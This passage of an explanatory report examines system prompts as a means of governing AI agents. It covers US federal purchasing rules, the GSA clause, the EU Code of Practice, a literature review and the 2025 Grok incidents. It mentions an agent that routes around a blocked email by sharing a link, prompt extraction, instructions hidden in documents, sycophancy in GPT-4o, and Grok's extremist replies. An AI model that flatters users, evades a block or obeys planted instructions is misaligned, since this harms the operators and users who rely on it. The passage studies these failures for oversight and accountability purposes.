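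With these policies, gpt-oss-120b's success rate on 26 business tasks rose from 49.2% to 82.3%, though some of the policies warned the agent about particular unreliable services in the benchmark. The result shows that written guidance can make an agent more useful. It doesn't show how much safer the checks made the agent, because the success rate measures completed tasks rather than broken rules.

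Putting a rule in context is useful even when a software check also enforces it. If the office agent has the email rule in context, it can ask the head of legal before it tries to send the contract. If it receives only an error from the email tool, it may assume the tool is broken and share the file through a link instead. *ActPlane* and *Sapien* both return an explanation when they block an action, so the agent has the rule, or at least the reason for the refusal, in context when it chooses its next step.

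## Prompts and policy text in law and public oversight

The system message is the easiest for an outsider to inspect of the three places where a company can put a rule. A regulator can read it without technical training, and its wording is evidence of what the operator wanted. If the regulator objects, the operator can quickly change the text. Governments have therefore begun to ask companies for their system messages, which legal texts usually call "system prompts".

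According to *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), this approach assumes that a reader can infer the operator's intention from the text and that the system will behave as the text describes. The second assumption often fails. In HiddenLayer's tests, models differed so widely that two agents with identical system messages could behave very differently.

The first assumption is safer, but an operator can also write a sentence mainly to satisfy a regulator. Some developers use software to write and optimize their prompts, and the results can be hard to interpret.

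### Federal purchasing in the United States

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

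That exception makes the system message relevant. Vendors can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the "or", a vendor can keep its system message private if it discloses something else. Disclosure may also affect which instructions are allowed. An instruction to favour one party's tax plan would break the principle if hidden but might not if shown to users, although the order also calls for nonpartisan tools.

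The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget. Its director told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) to request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable-use policy, the model's documentation cards, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Neumann and colleagues note that documentation cards usually omit the system message.

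An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. This can include system messages that guide the model when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and any system messages or filters that a reseller added to someone else's model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Neumann and colleagues point out that Vought's list doesn't mention system messages under model evaluations, and infer that he assumed reading them was enough. That inference is a little harsh, because the same tier lets an agency request bias test results, which it could compare with the system messages. But both requests are optional, and the vendor runs the tests. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

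The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has since put more weight on behaviour. Its new contract clause for AI took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that substantially increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance. Rewriting the system message could count as such a change.

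The clause covers agents as well as chatbots, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the old principles (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that "ideological" could mean very different things to different people. Because the test depends on how that term is defined, it could be as open to interpretation as a prompt.

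### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they intend such a model to behave. They must state its principles, how it should prioritize conflicting principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse, and they must provide its system prompt.

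The Future of Life Institute (2025) says independent evaluators should also get the system message, along with access to the model's reasoning and to versions with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators could then run the model with the message and measure its effect, which someone who only reads the message can't do.

The Code doesn't specify which system message a company must provide when it uses several. Chan argues that the company should provide the messages for all its own products that use the model. For example, the chat version of xAI's Grok 4 model had an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain loaded political questions. The version for outside developers lacked this instruction, so either message alone would have given the AI Office incomplete information.

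Chan thinks the Code probably doesn't cover system messages written by other companies that build on the model, because the model's provider can't foresee them. If Chan is right, the AI Office would never receive the office agent's email rule. The AI Office could interpret the Code differently.

| | US order and guidance | GSA contract clause | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company discloses | Basic documentation; the system message only if an agency asks for it or the vendor offers it | Documentation and testing methods on request; harmful changes within seven days | Intended behaviour, including the system message |
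| Who receives it | The agency buying the model | The government as customer | The AI Office and independent evaluators |
| Whether it binds | It binds agencies, and vendors through their contracts; outsiders gain no right to sue | Yes, in contracts that include it | It is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind companies that don't sign |
| Position in late 2026 | In force; the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless extended | In force since 19 October 2026 | Under the AI Act's timetable, enforcement could begin on 2 August 2026 |

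*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the timetable and lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. A company that doesn't sign the Code can show compliance in other ways, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's.

Few other governments have addressed system messages directly. Neumann and colleagues found only eight relevant policy documents. One, a British framework for public-sector projects, recommends documenting system prompts. A draft guide from Singapore proposes testing how these prompts affect a system's behaviour, such as whether it discloses data or blocks too much.

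### What 287 papers claim about system messages

To find out whether research supports these approaches, Neumann and colleagues searched for papers from 2022 to 2025 and narrowed 923 records to 287. From each paper, they extracted claims about what system-level instructions (system messages and other standing instructions) could or couldn't do. The claims concerned eight kinds of goal, and the papers disagreed about all eight.

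| Goal | Claim that it can be met | Claim that it can't, or not reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly reduces unsafe outputs | Models follow built-in values more reliably than values a user defines |
| Accessibility | Developers can change behaviour instantly by editing text | People can read the text but can't predict its effect |
| Adaptability | Describing a role or field suits a model to a job | Roles have little effect, or a largely random one |
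| Performance | Well-designed instructions raise accuracy | System messages make no measurable difference |
| Stability | Ranking instructions keeps behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction more reliably |
| Security | Defensive instructions block many attacks | Attackers can extract the instructions or exploit them |
| Implementation (how to write and maintain prompts) | Software can write prompts that improve performance | Those prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
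| Auditability | Documentation lets auditors trace prompts across decisions | Frequent edits make it hard to establish which version was active |

The review collects claims without measuring effects, so a regulator can't use it to find out how often a particular instruction works. It gives a paper about a weak model from 2023 the same weight as one about a leading model from 2025, and two contradictory claims may both be true of the models tested. Regulators therefore have reason not to assume that a result for one system will hold for another.

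Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators who treat the text as a control could get a "false sense of control". A company could submit a system message carefully worded to match every principle in a law, and officials could consider the risk dealt with even though nobody had checked how the system behaves. Because prompts are easy to edit, officials might also start using them for problems that text can't fix. Disclosed text can also go out of date, and the researchers point out that the Code requires neither a change log nor a new evaluation when a company edits its system message.

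They add that more capable models can't solve this problem by themselves. Better models might well follow instructions more reliably, which would make the text a better guide to their behaviour, but a regulator would still need tests to know how much better.

### Why disclosure can still be useful

Disclosing an assistant's instructions is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a shopping assistant's system message includes an instruction to conceal a product's defects, a regulator can object without measuring how often the assistant follows it. But a well-worded message doesn't show that the assistant is honest.

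Evaluators can also test a disclosed message by running the model with it, without it, and with one sentence removed, then comparing the results. Chan notes that a statement of intended behaviour gives developers a baseline for spotting problems. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it flattered users, which conflicted with the company's stated intentions. Outsiders need the same baseline to distinguish a malfunction from a choice the company made.

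The main objection to disclosing system messages is that they can contain configuration details that help an attacker. But studies in the Neumann review consistently found that attackers could extract system messages from many models. Secrecy therefore may not stop a determined attacker from reading a message, although it does stop most users. An operator can also leave passwords and internal addresses out of the message.

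Neumann and colleagues accept disclosure as a starting point. They recommend that companies keep a record of versions, test how instructions from different authors interact, and meet set thresholds before release.

### The Grok episodes of 2025

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system message that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system messages on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

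In July, The Verge and other outlets reported that the published files included a new instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction. Anyone could compare the versions on GitHub to see what xAI had changed.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had been live for 16 hours and had made the bot susceptible to extremist posts by users. The company said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible. Those it named included instructions to reflect the tone of the post the bot was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. It did not name the line that reporters had noticed, though it named a similar one.

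The explanation is plausible, because an instruction to match a post's tone has a different effect when the bot replies to an extremist post than when it replies to a recipe. But outsiders couldn't confirm it from the published files, which didn't include the full context of the offending replies or prove which instructions the live bot had received. Outsiders also couldn't tell from the files who had made the change in May, or how much Grok's training had contributed in either case.

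The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Willison examined its system message and found no instruction to do so, which let outsiders rule out the simplest explanation. xAI later said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that it should look for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then edited the system message to discourage the searches, even though the original text hadn't obviously caused them.

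### What a disclosed prompt leaves out

A disclosed system message is only one part of what determines an agent's action. It leaves out the tool definitions, history, retrieved text, tool results, saved notes and task, as well as everything the model learned in training.

In the office example, the system message makes up 900 of the 13,420 tokens, or about 7%. Someone who read only the system message would know that the company forbids outside email, but not that a saved note had an old address for Reyes, that a search had missed the list of exempt firms, or that a shared document contained a false claim that the company had withdrawn the rule. They also wouldn't know whether the model, as trained, usually follows the latest request over an earlier rule.

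To explain one email, an investigator would need the full, exact context the model received in the call that produced it, and the versions of the model and harness. They would then have to replay the call many times, changing one item at a time, as Anthropic did with its hacking incidents.

Publishing such records would often be unacceptable. The office agent's context, for example, contains Priya's morning conversation and a confidential contract. Governments have similar concerns about their own records. As Will describes it, the GSA clause defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works. A company could instead publish its system messages and give the full records only to investigators, under confidentiality rules.

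### Who answers for the action

Suppose the office agent sends the Halden contract to Reyes despite the rule. The provider trained the model, the company wrote the system message and chose the tools, and Priya made the request. If the model had followed the rule more reliably, if the company had added a software check, or if Priya hadn't asked, the agent wouldn't have sent the email. All three contributed, but that doesn't show how to divide the blame.

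A more useful question is who could have prevented the failure at a reasonable cost. The table applies this test to five invented versions of the case. A court might reach different answers, depending on the contracts and the applicable law.

| Why the agent sent the contract | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The company never wrote the email rule | The company |
| The model ignored a clear rule | The provider, through training; the company, through testing and a software check |
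| A summary dropped a rule typed into the chat | Whoever supplied the harness |
| Priya approved the email after a clear warning | Priya, unless the company gave her authority to approve it |
| A stranger hid an instruction in a document | The stranger; failing that, the provider and the company |

OpenAI's chain of command ranks whose instruction should prevail, but it doesn't assign liability when the model gets the ranking wrong. Contracts can assign that liability. Will reports that under the GSA clause, the prime contractor (the company that deals directly with the government) remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the affected order. The clause gives the agency one company to hold to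 account, even if several wrote parts of the context.

CGP (2026), a contractors' trade association, objected to an earlier draft. It argued that most contractors use or integrate other companies' models, can't guarantee a model's neutrality, and should answer only for what they control. The association has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but an integrator can't change a commercial model's weights. It can still choose the model, test it with the system message it has written, and add software checks. Holding the integrator responsible for those decisions is fair, even if it isn't responsible for the model's training.

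To make those decisions well, an integrator needs information from the others who write the agent's instructions. Neumann and colleagues note that companies at different points in the supply chain often can't see one another's instructions. A provider could change its instructions and weaken a rule that an integrator had tested the week before. The integrator would have seven days to report a material change to the government. But unless the provider told it about the change or it regularly repeated its tests, it might not notice until the agent broke the rule.
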